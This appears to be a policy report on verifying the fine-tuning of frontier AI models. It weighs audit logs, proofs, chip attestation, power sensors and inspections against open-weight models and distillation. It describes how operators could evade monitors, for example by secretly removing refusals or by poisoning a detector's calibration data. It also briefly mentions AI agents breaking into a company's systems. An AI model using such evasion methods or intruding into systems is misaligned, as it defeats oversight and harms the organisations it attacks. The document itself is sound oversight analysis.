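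In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) have the host run software that writes a signed record of every update during training, containing a hash of the data and a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after. The software also immediately repeats a random 1 percent of the updates. On a model with 2 billion weights, this made training at most 19 percent slower and used at most 11 percent more memory. The method detected nearly every addition, removal or substitution of data large enough to poison a model, including additions that the memorization test can't reliably find.

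Liu and Sharma tested long initial training runs, where random checks have many chances to catch cheating. The insurer's 500 forms, in batches of five, would make 2,000 updates over 20 passes. If OpenAI inserted 10 dishonest updates, randomly checking 1 percent of all updates would catch the cheating less than 10 percent of the time. But the job is small enough that the software could repeat every update for roughly the cost of a second job.

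The software's main weakness is that it runs on the host's own machines. Its speed depends on an obfuscated program that the host supposedly can't alter, imitate or take apart, which Liu and Sharma call an engineering assumption. This seems reasonable for their purpose, a public leaderboard of research results, but a large developer with physical control of the computers would have far more time and motive to break the program. Repeating a sample of jobs on the inspector's own machines would limit the damage if the developer succeeded.

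### Proofs and signed reports

A zero-knowledge proof could let the inspector verify the training without repeating it or seeing the data. The proof shows mathematically that a computation followed stated rules, and anyone can check it without learning the private inputs. OpenAI would publish hashes of the insurer's file and the base model, then prove that each update to the weights came from training that model on that file.

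*zkDL* (2023) introduced what it describes as the first such proof for training deep neural networks. Liu and Sharma say it takes just under a second per update for a model with 10 million weights. If the time grew in proportion to model size, proving the insurer's 2,000 updates to a model with 100 billion weights could take more than seven months. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) calls adapters the natural starting point for proofs that need less computation, because most of the model stays fixed.

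*VeriLoRA* (2025) reports proofs of adapter training on models with billions of weights, but presents methods that need less time and hardware as a goal. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) describe a proof that ties a fine-tuned model to a public base model, a committed dataset and a declared training program, and can also enforce quotas on the data. They call this feasible today, but that is their own assessment, and no fine-tuning service appears to use it.

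Such proofs reveal more about the host than about the customer. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that they don't hide the training procedure, which is often a trade secret. Even a perfect proof of correctness doesn't show whether the customer's data were harmful. A proof described in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* comes closer to a safety test. It lets a trainer prove that a model achieves a claimed score on inputs the auditor chose, and the work required doesn't grow with the length of training. The auditor could choose dangerous requests and score the model on whether it refuses them, although a model can do well on those requests and misbehave on others.

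Secure hardware offers a faster way to check a training job. In remote attestation, the manufacturer builds a secret key into a chip. When a job starts, the chip hashes the software it loads. It can later use this key to sign a report listing that hash and the hashes of the data and the finished weights. The inspector checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key. If the software is an approved training program and the hashes match the declaration, the inspector does not need to repeat the job.

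Some of the hardware an inspector would need already exists. Nvidia sells chips with a feature called Confidential Computing, which runs programs in a protected area that the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or alter. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, expect that hardware could report the computing, data and training methods used, and let auditors test a model without seeing its weights. The open problems they list are resistance to tampering, privacy, cost and the long time needed to change chip designs.

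The scheme fails if somebody extracts the key, because the thief can then sign false reports. An inspector from another country would also have to trust the chip's designer and factory. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey which found that no single method of checking a chip's design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Nobody can repair hardware flaws once the chips are installed.

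How much this matters depends on the adversary. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 ways to monitor and control models in use. The basic technology for 15 of them was already in commercial production, but Ansari judged none adequate against a state that runs the models itself. A US regulator checking a US company faces an easier problem than a Chinese inspector checking a US government project. The regulator could use attestation sooner, especially if the company risks heavy fines for a false report.

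### Inspectors on site

Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that greater physical access can often replace verification methods that aren't ready. If governments agreed to let them in, inspectors could immediately start counting chips and installing cameras at the host's facilities.

An inspector might choose 30 jobs from the service's register, watch engineers retrieve the files and weights, check the hashes and have some jobs repeated. The inspector should also confirm that customers are using the declared model, since Ansari lists among the threats to any such regime a host that lies about which model it is running. The inspector could send questions through the ordinary customer interface and put the same questions to the declared weights on a trusted machine. With randomness switched off, the answers should nearly always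 agree.

This mostly takes staff time and requires no new technology. But a screen in OpenAI's office shows whatever OpenAI's software sends to it, so hashes computed on OpenAI's machines prove little. The inspector needs a separate computer that both sides trust. Scher and Thiergart say such mutually trusted computing would be difficult to achieve between rival states, and Baker and colleagues list building small trusted clusters as unfinished work.

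### The developer's own fine-tuning

The checks described so far all start from a declared job. An OpenAI team could copy the weights of GPT-6.2 to a few research machines, fine-tune away its refusals and delete the logs, and the register of customer fine-tuning jobs would still be complete and accurate.

The usual answer is compute accounting, in which a data center keeps a register of what its chips did, a verifier confirms the entries, and the operator shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. Scher and Thiergart describe this as a way to rule out large training runs. Baker and colleagues cover only activities that use thousands of high-end chips for several months, and warn that small violations may be hard to distinguish from statistical noise.

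A fine-tuning job is far smaller than that. A cluster of 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the accounts are accurate to within 1 percent, 72,000 chip-hours could go unexplained, enough for about 43,000 jobs of 10 million tokens each. To notice one missing job of that size, the accounts would have to be accurate to about one part in four million. The draft treaty's ban on large post-training runs starts at 0.4 percent of the month's capacity, which is also within the 1 percent margin.

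Limits on the connections between chips don't help either. Scher and Thiergart favour them as a way to prevent large distributed training runs, and Article VII of the draft treaty includes them. In one example, 128 chips have fast links to each other, but their connection to the outside is only fast enough to answer customers, not to train together with other groups. At the speed assumed above, those 128 chips could finish the 10-million-token job on their own in under a minute.

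Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover large-scale AI work on its own. The last column of the table applies their comments on small-scale use of frontier models to a single secret fine-tuning job.

| Layer | How it would work | Main obstacle | Could it expose one small job? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record their own activity for confidential analysis | Untrusted suppliers; some chips may need replacing | Perhaps |
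| Network taps | Vetted devices copy traffic between chips and compare it with declared work | The strongest versions need new hardware around the chips | Perhaps |
| Sensors on chips | Power readings show total use, and repeated jobs show how much of it the register explains | Needs trusted clusters and good predictions of each job's power use | Unlikely |
| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations confidentially | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are | Unlikely |
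| Staff interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistent accounts | Accomplices may lie well | Unlikely |
| National intelligence | Agencies use human sources and intercepted communications | Other countries can't easily verify the findings | Unlikely |

The three layers that depend on people are closest to being ready. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the three technical layers until researchers have made substantial progress and other teams have tried to break them. Scher and Thiergart also say that most of the methods they reviewed need years of development. But small jobs are the easiest to keep secret, because one engineer could run an ordinary fine-tuning job, while training a frontier model takes hundreds of people, any of whom might talk.

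Sensors may be able to do better than the table suggests. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded it for 23.4 hours. A program learned the electrical pattern of declared work (idling and answering requests) and raised an alarm at anything else. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among requests, including episodes only five seconds long, with a typical delay of three seconds. It also flagged nearly all ordinary training, including full fine-tuning and adapters.

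This approach doesn't add up chip-hours, so it avoids the problem of the 1 percent margin. It works for chips that are supposed to do no training, so a host would have to divide its data center. Sensors would monitor the chips that serve customers, and a much smaller group of chips would be reserved for declared training. On the training chips, a secret job would produce much the same current as a permitted one, so the inspector would again have to compare registers with chip-hours.

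The result is also far from a working system. The model had only 168 million weights, and the tests did not include an operator who adjusted the training to fool the detector. The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. Earlier detectors were less reliable against evasion. Kimpson cites one whose detection rate fell to 43 percent when the operator diluted adapter training with other work.

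An operator can also spoil the detector during setup, because the verifier has to set the alarm threshold using recordings of permitted work on the operator's own chips. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to about 28 minutes of these recordings, the detector missed all the training in one of the hidden runs and raised no alarm on permitted work. The detector still caught undisguised training, so a test with that kind of training didn't reveal the fault.

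An inspector could also look for the secret model's output. Cankaya and colleagues propose devices that hash everything entering or leaving a data center. An auditor can later pick a hash and require the operator to produce the original data in a secure facility, where a computer checks whether a declared model gives the same answer to the same request. If OpenAI secretly fine-tuned GPT-6.2 and served a client with the result, its answers wouldn't match those of any declared model.

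Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months, but they have published only a design. The device wouldn't detect a model whose answers never left the building. Reproducing answers exactly is also difficult, and their design doesn't cover the secure facility. The operator would have to store all its traffic for as long as the auditor might ask for it, which could be much longer than OpenAI's usual 30 days.

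Watching the weights may be more practical than watching the chips. Fine-tuning a frontier model requires loading its weights, and there are far fewer copies of the weights than chips. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers could encrypt every copy so that only chips with approved security features could decrypt it, which might make all uses of the model known. In a weaker version that needs no new chips, the developer keeps the weights in a store that logs every access, and inspectors check each access against a declaration. That would deter careless or reluctant employees, but not a company whose managers controlled the store and had decided to cheat.

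Where inspectors can't be sure that chips aren't doing prohibited work, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would have the operator switch those chips off and let inspectors verify that they stay off. Applying this rule to every chip that could run a small fine-tuning job would shut down most of the industry.

### Inspecting a file without copying it

The insurer's forms contain injuries, addresses and bank details, and repeating the job exposes them to the inspector. Choi and colleagues' method also requires the weights and the training code, which OpenAI will want to protect at least as much. The researchers suggest using a cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The files would never leave that cluster, and the verifier would ordinarily hold only hashes.

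For the insurer's job, an inspection could run as follows.

1. The inspector picks the job from the register after OpenAI has filed the declaration, so OpenAI can't prepare for it.
2. OpenAI loads the forms, the base model and the training code into the sealed cluster, which confirms that their hashes match the declaration.
3. The cluster repeats the job, runs the authority's own tests on the model and has an auditing agent read the forms.
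4. OpenAI and the inspector both see the report before it leaves. For most jobs it contains only the job number, the scores and a pass.
5. If the agent finds a problem, one authorized person reads the relevant forms inside the facility, with names and account numbers removed.

The fourth step matters because a long report could carry private data out of the cluster. Cankaya and colleagues address the same risk in their device with a passive splitter in the cable, which sends the operator a copy of everything the verifier receives. The operator can then confirm that only hashes are leaving.

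With Liu and Sharma's records, a verifier can check whether a particular text was in the training data without opening the file. An authority with a list of known weapons manuals could check for each one without learning anything else about the insurer's forms. The method finds copied passages but would miss a manual that a customer had paraphrased.

A data owner could also certify files in advance. *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training*, a thesis from Delft University of Technology, describes a scheme in which a bank publishes a commitment to its approved records. A trainer then proves how much its data overlaps with those records, without showing either set to the auditor. So far the scheme works only for linear and logistic regression, which are much simpler than a language model.

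Most of these inspections depend on the host keeping the file, which a hosted-only rule would require. The host could store an encrypted copy for, say, two years and split the key with the authority, so that neither could open the file alone. The insurer would have to tell its policyholders that the host might keep their claims for that long.

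## What customization would escape the rule, and what would the rule cost?

A hosted-only rule would keep GPT-6.2 on declared services, but anyone avoiding those services could fine-tune an open-weight model about as capable as the best closed models of four to seven months earlier. They could also train another model on a closed model's answers, or customize a closed model without changing its weights. The rule would also leave honest customers with less privacy and fewer suppliers, and researchers would lose access to some of the models they study.

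### Open-weight models

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By this score, the best open-weight model lagged the best closed models by four months on average, measured daily from January 1 to May 28, 2026. This measure treats an open model as having caught up when its score is statistically close to the closed model's or higher. The lag rises to six months if the open model has to score higher.

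The real lag may be longer. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers aim for high scores on public ones. It also notes that companies with closed models don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models?* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, but adds that faults at the companies running the open models during private tests may exaggerate the difference.

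The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested cybersecurity separately in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it matched one released almost seven months before it. AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released in the first nine months of 2025. The table includes two newer results from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

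| What the test covered | Measured by | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Many benchmarks, January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Short cybersecurity tasks, GLM-5.2 | AISI | 4 months |
| Simulated attacks on networks, GLM-5.2 | AISI | Almost 7 months |
| Cybersecurity index, October 2026 | Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months |
| Visual reasoning about furniture assembly, September 2026 | Epoch AI | About 7 months |

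If these lags persist, the rule would delay people who want to fine-tune a model in private, but it wouldn't stop them. Suppose a developer releases a closed model in January that can plan a serious cyberattack. By August, somebody could probably download an open-weight model with similar abilities and train away its refusals. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that models small enough for consumer chips match frontier performance within a year. An attacker could then fine-tune such a model at home, without a cloud company seeing the job.

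Open-weight models are already ahead of some closed models that customers can fine-tune. On Epoch AI's index, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in May 2026, against 137.6 for GPT-4.1, the strongest model still open to fine-tuning on OpenAI's platform. That 14-point gap is larger than the average gap of 8 points between the best closed and open models. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 156.3, so a host can offer a better model than the open-weight ones, but the margins of error for Gemini and Kimi overlap.

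The illustrative rule's compute threshold would also miss strong models. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10^24 operations, below the rule's threshold of 10^25. By a speculative estimate, GPT-5 took about 11 times as much compute, yet it scored only 1.8 points higher than K2.5. Moonshot could publish a model like K2.5 without breaking the rule, and anyone could then fine-tune it without declaring the job.

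A rule adopted only in the United States would not bind the Chinese companies that publish most of the leading open-weight models. Washington had not banned those models by mid-October, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026). But China may restrict them itself. *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, 2026) describes a draft that would require a licence to export the weights of a model that took at least 10^26 operations to train, has at least 2 trillion weights, or ranks among the world's top ten. Customers abroad could still use Chinese models over the network, according to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026).

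The draft therefore resembles the illustrative rule's ban on handing over weights, although it covers only exports. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) notes that technology already in the public domain is exempt, and ChinaTalk points out that this gives companies a reason to publish before the rules become final. On December 3 the law firm still described the draft as a proposal.

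### Companies that return the weights

The insurer wouldn't need its own engineers to fine-tune an open-weight model, because some companies will do the training and hand over the result. In July 2026 the cloud company Crusoe launched a service in which a customer chooses a base model, such as a Qwen or DeepSeek model, and uploads a data file. According to Help Net Security's *Crusoe brings serverless fine-tuning to AI model development*, Crusoe trains an adapter and returns the weights in a standard format. The customer can run them on Crusoe's machines or anywhere else. Together AI's *Together Post-Training* offers supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning of Qwen, GLM and Kimi models, but the customer writes the training program.

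Until the provider hands over the weights, a verifier could inspect such a job much as it would inspect one at OpenAI. Crusoe advertises a record that traces every tuned model to the exact data and settings used to produce it, which is most of what a declaration needs. Together's service would take more work to inspect, because the verifier would have to read the customer's program as well as the data. But once the customer has the weights, it can train them again in private, and even a thorough model check before delivery would not cover that later training.

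A regulator could still make these companies identify their customers and keep records. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can work after a model's weights are published if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. Tuning companies are one candidate. Their records would cover many customers who have nothing to hide, but anyone who wanted to avoid being recorded could rent chips instead, which Together also offers, and train the model themselves.

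### Theft and distillation

Thieves who copied the weights of GPT-6.2 could fine-tune a frontier model with no lag, and their work would not appear in the register of declared jobs. A hosted-only rule would reduce the number of people who hold the weights, but each additional cloud company that hosts them is another place they could be stolen from. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) uses Meta's first LLaMA model to illustrate how hard it is to limit who gets a file. Meta offered LLaMA to approved researchers in 2023, and a copy soon spread over file-sharing networks.

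Distillation requires only the model's answers. Someone sends a closed model many requests, saves the answers and trains another model on them. The practice is common and often legitimate; developers, for example, distil their own large models into cheaper ones. Without permission, distillation lets a competitor copy abilities at a fraction of the original cost, and Anthropic expects the copy will usually lack the original's safeguards.

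Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), it accused three Chinese AI companies of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September its count had reached nearly 200 million exchanges in five campaigns, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic accusa Alibaba e DeepSeek*. The largest campaign accounted for 151 million of them between May and July. These are one company's figures about its competitors, and outsiders can't easily check them.

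In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that distillers were obtaining around 90 to 99 percent less data because of new defences. If attempts continued at the scale of the September total, a 90 percent cut would still leave 20 million exchanges, more than Anthropic reported in February, and a 99 percent cut would leave 2 million.

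The illustrative rule wouldn't cover this training, because the distiller never touches the closed model's weights, but the computing limits in MIRI's draft treaty might. If each of the 151 million exchanges contained 1,000 tokens, training an existing model with 100 billion weights on them would take about 9 × 10^22 operations. This is nine times the draft's reporting threshold, but just below the level at which it bans post-training runs.

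A regulator could extend the rule to distilled models, as the legislature's version of New York's RAISE Act did. The regulator would then have to establish which closed model the training data came from. The host is best placed to notice large-scale copying, but the February campaigns averaged only about 670 exchanges per account, which could pass for ordinary use. Identity checks limited to fine-tuning customers would miss those accounts, so the rule would need to cover other heavy users too.

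### Customization without training

The insurer could also leave the weights alone and give GPT-6.2 the relevant material with each request. Let *x* be a claims form, *c* the other text the model receives with it, and *θ* the weights. The probability that the model gives the answer *y* is

*p*(*y* | *c*, *x*, *θ*).

Fine-tuning changes *θ*, while the methods below change only *c*.

With instructions, the simplest method, the insurer describes the layout it wants and adds a few worked examples. With retrieval, software searches the insurer's records for the old claims most similar to the new one and adds them to the request. With memory, the software saves notes from earlier work and includes them in later requests, so the system's behaviour can change over months without any training. Tools let the model look up a policy or send a payment, and the result of each action becomes part of *c*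 for the next step.

These methods can replace much ordinary fine-tuning. The insurer's 500 forms come to about 500,000 tokens, and GPT-4.1 accepts about a million, so the whole training file would fit in one request. Sending it with every claim would be expensive, but retrieving the five most similar forms would add only 5,000 tokens. OpenAI's and Laurie Voss's accounts of customers turning to better prompts also suggest that fine-tuning is often replaceable. Fine-tuning still has advantages when a task is hard to describe, or when a small trained model would cost less than a large one with long instructions.

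Instructions are a weaker substitute for fine-tuning when a customer wants to remove safeguards, since the safety training stays in the weights and the model may refuse. Tools are a bigger concern because they can give a model new abilities. A model that passed all of OpenAI's safety categories might do far more damage once connected to a company's payment system. A rule about weights would not detect this change, because there would be no training job for the host to declare and the hash of the weights would still match the one in the register.

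The host can see some of this customization because instructions, retrieved documents and requests to use tools all pass through its computers, where probes or other monitors can check them. An authority worried about these methods would therefore need reports on how customers use covered models, as well as a register of training. It could also regulate particular uses. According to Shivam, China's draft covers model weights and also AI agents (systems that act through tools) built for sensitive settings such as national defence and critical infrastructure.

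### What honest users would lose

The rule would give developers more say over what customers can build. Kapoor and colleagues observe that closed developers decide alone what counts as acceptable behaviour, while anyone who can fine-tune an open-weight model can decide differently. Ayala, whose classifier for violent content failed Microsoft's data screen, can train an open-weight model instead. If the rule covered every model good enough for her task, she would need a host's permission. The law could give customers a right to appeal to an independent body, but appeals would take time and the body would need staff.

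Prices might rise too. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* explains that any company with servers can offer an open-weight model, so competition pushes the price towards the cost of computing. Several declared hosts could compete similarly, but only if the developer shared the weights with them. The illustrative rule also doesn't require developers to offer fine-tuning. If every developer followed OpenAI in closing its service, customers would have no legal way to fine-tune a covered model.

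The rule would make sensitive data more exposed. A hospital could no longer fine-tune a covered model on its own machines. It would have to upload its patients' records to a host, which would keep a copy for inspectors. Encryption and split keys would reduce the risk of a leak, but some hospitals may be unable to send the records anywhere, however well the host protects them. Only training on one's own machines avoids this problem completely, because customers of Crusoe and Together also upload their data.

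A hosted model can also be retired, as fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 will be in January, whereas someone who downloads a model can run it indefinitely. Kapoor and colleagues add that retiring models prevents scientists from repeating earlier experiments. A law could require hosts to keep tuned models running for several years, or to deposit old models with a public archive. Either requirement would cost money but leave the checkpoint in place.

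Customers who use open-weight models still depend on somebody to publish the next one. In *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke warns that start-ups and research institutions have come to rely on Chinese models whose supply Beijing could cut off. They would keep the models they had already downloaded, but these models would gradually fall behind.

Research access may be the hardest thing to replace under the rule. Studying a model's activations or changing its weights requires access that ordinary customers of closed models don't have, and AISI says some of its own safety research depends on open weights. Nguyen and colleagues developed Antibody on open-weight models, and Youstra and colleagues developed their probe on such models too, so the rule could slow research that would make hosted services safer. Small models would remain available, but emergent misalignment was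 strongest in large ones. Some safety research also needs a model without safeguards. A developer could let approved researchers run such experiments on its own machines, though it might be reluctant to approve a study likely to embarrass it.

### Open weights or hosted control

A supporter of open weights can accept that published models do some harm and still reject the rule. If the lag stays at four to seven months, a person determined to misuse a model can wait, while the rule would burden hospitals, small companies and researchers permanently. It would also make people defending against attacks depend on a few companies. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a company that distributes open-weight models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Hugging Face could use the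 model without permission from OpenAI or any of its competitors.

On this view, governments should restrict particular dangerous abilities and leave the rest of the model open. Some developers already try to restrict their models this way. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent and Moonshot reduced their newest models' ability to assist cyberattacks before releasing them. Ding and Anderson don't report whether fine-tuning can restore that ability.

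The main argument for hosted control is that a developer can restrict or withdraw a hosted model but not weights that others have copied. AISI found that the safeguards of the open-weight models it tested were barely an obstacle. Even a delay of a few months helps, because it gives the people responsible for banks and hospitals time to use the stronger closed models to find and fix weaknesses.

In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues reviewed seven kinds of misuse and found too little research to establish how much risk open-weight models add beyond that from closed models and web searches. More evidence has since appeared, at least for cybersecurity. Ding and Anderson cite a report by the security company CrowdStrike that hackers used DeepSeek's model in attacks on organizations in 14 countries, though this doesn't establish that the attackers would have failed without an open-weight model. Epoch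 AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn newly published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

The argument for hosting is strongest for a model with a dangerous ability that no open-weight model has. It is weak for a model like GPT-4.1, since people can already download a better open-weight model.

### Where the rule would still matter

Suppose a particular kind of harm requires a model with capability *k*. Let *O* be the best capability anyone can get from open weights, including by fine-tuning them, and *F* the capability of the best closed model. The rule can prevent the harm only if

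*O* < *k* ≤ *F*.

If *k* is at or below *O*, an attacker can use open weights, and if *k* is above *F*, nobody can cause the harm yet. For harms below *O*, the share *e* in the earlier formula will probably be close to zero.

A better rule would therefore cover models that are well ahead of any open-weight model, rather than those above a fixed amount of computing. An authority could fine-tune each new closed model and the best open-weight models, compare them, and apply the rule if the closed model could do something dangerous that the others couldn't. Government testers already make simpler comparisons. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks when it was released, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

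The authority would repeat the tests as new open-weight models appeared and drop a closed model from the rule once open-weight models caught up with it. Customers could then have the closed model tuned anywhere the developer allowed, and researchers might get its weights. The Manhattan Institute proposes a compatible arrangement, in which American developers would get an antitrust exemption to cooperate on security if they regularly released open-weight models after independent risk tests. This would reduce the rule's costs, because the rule would cover fewer models and for a shorter time.

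But the time might be very short. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November 2026, so at a lag of four to seven months, open-weight models would catch up between March and June 2027. Hosts have often taken longer to open a model to fine-tuning. Amazon offered fine-tuning of Claude 3 Haiku to all Bedrock customers about eight months after Anthropic released the model. On that schedule, the rule would keep the weights from customers while that mattered, but inspectors would have no customers' fine-tuning jobs to examine until the model had left the rule's scope.

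The checkpoint would be more useful if developers offered fine-tuning soon after release, or if the lag grew. The lag could grow if China adopts its draft and other countries also restrict powerful weights. Alibaba has already unveiled the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without releasing the weights, according to Ding and Anderson. If the lag were two years, a host that opened fine-tuning after eight months would have 16 months in which it inspected something customers couldn't get elsewhere. Distillation could shorten that period, so hosts would have to watch for large-scale copying throughout.
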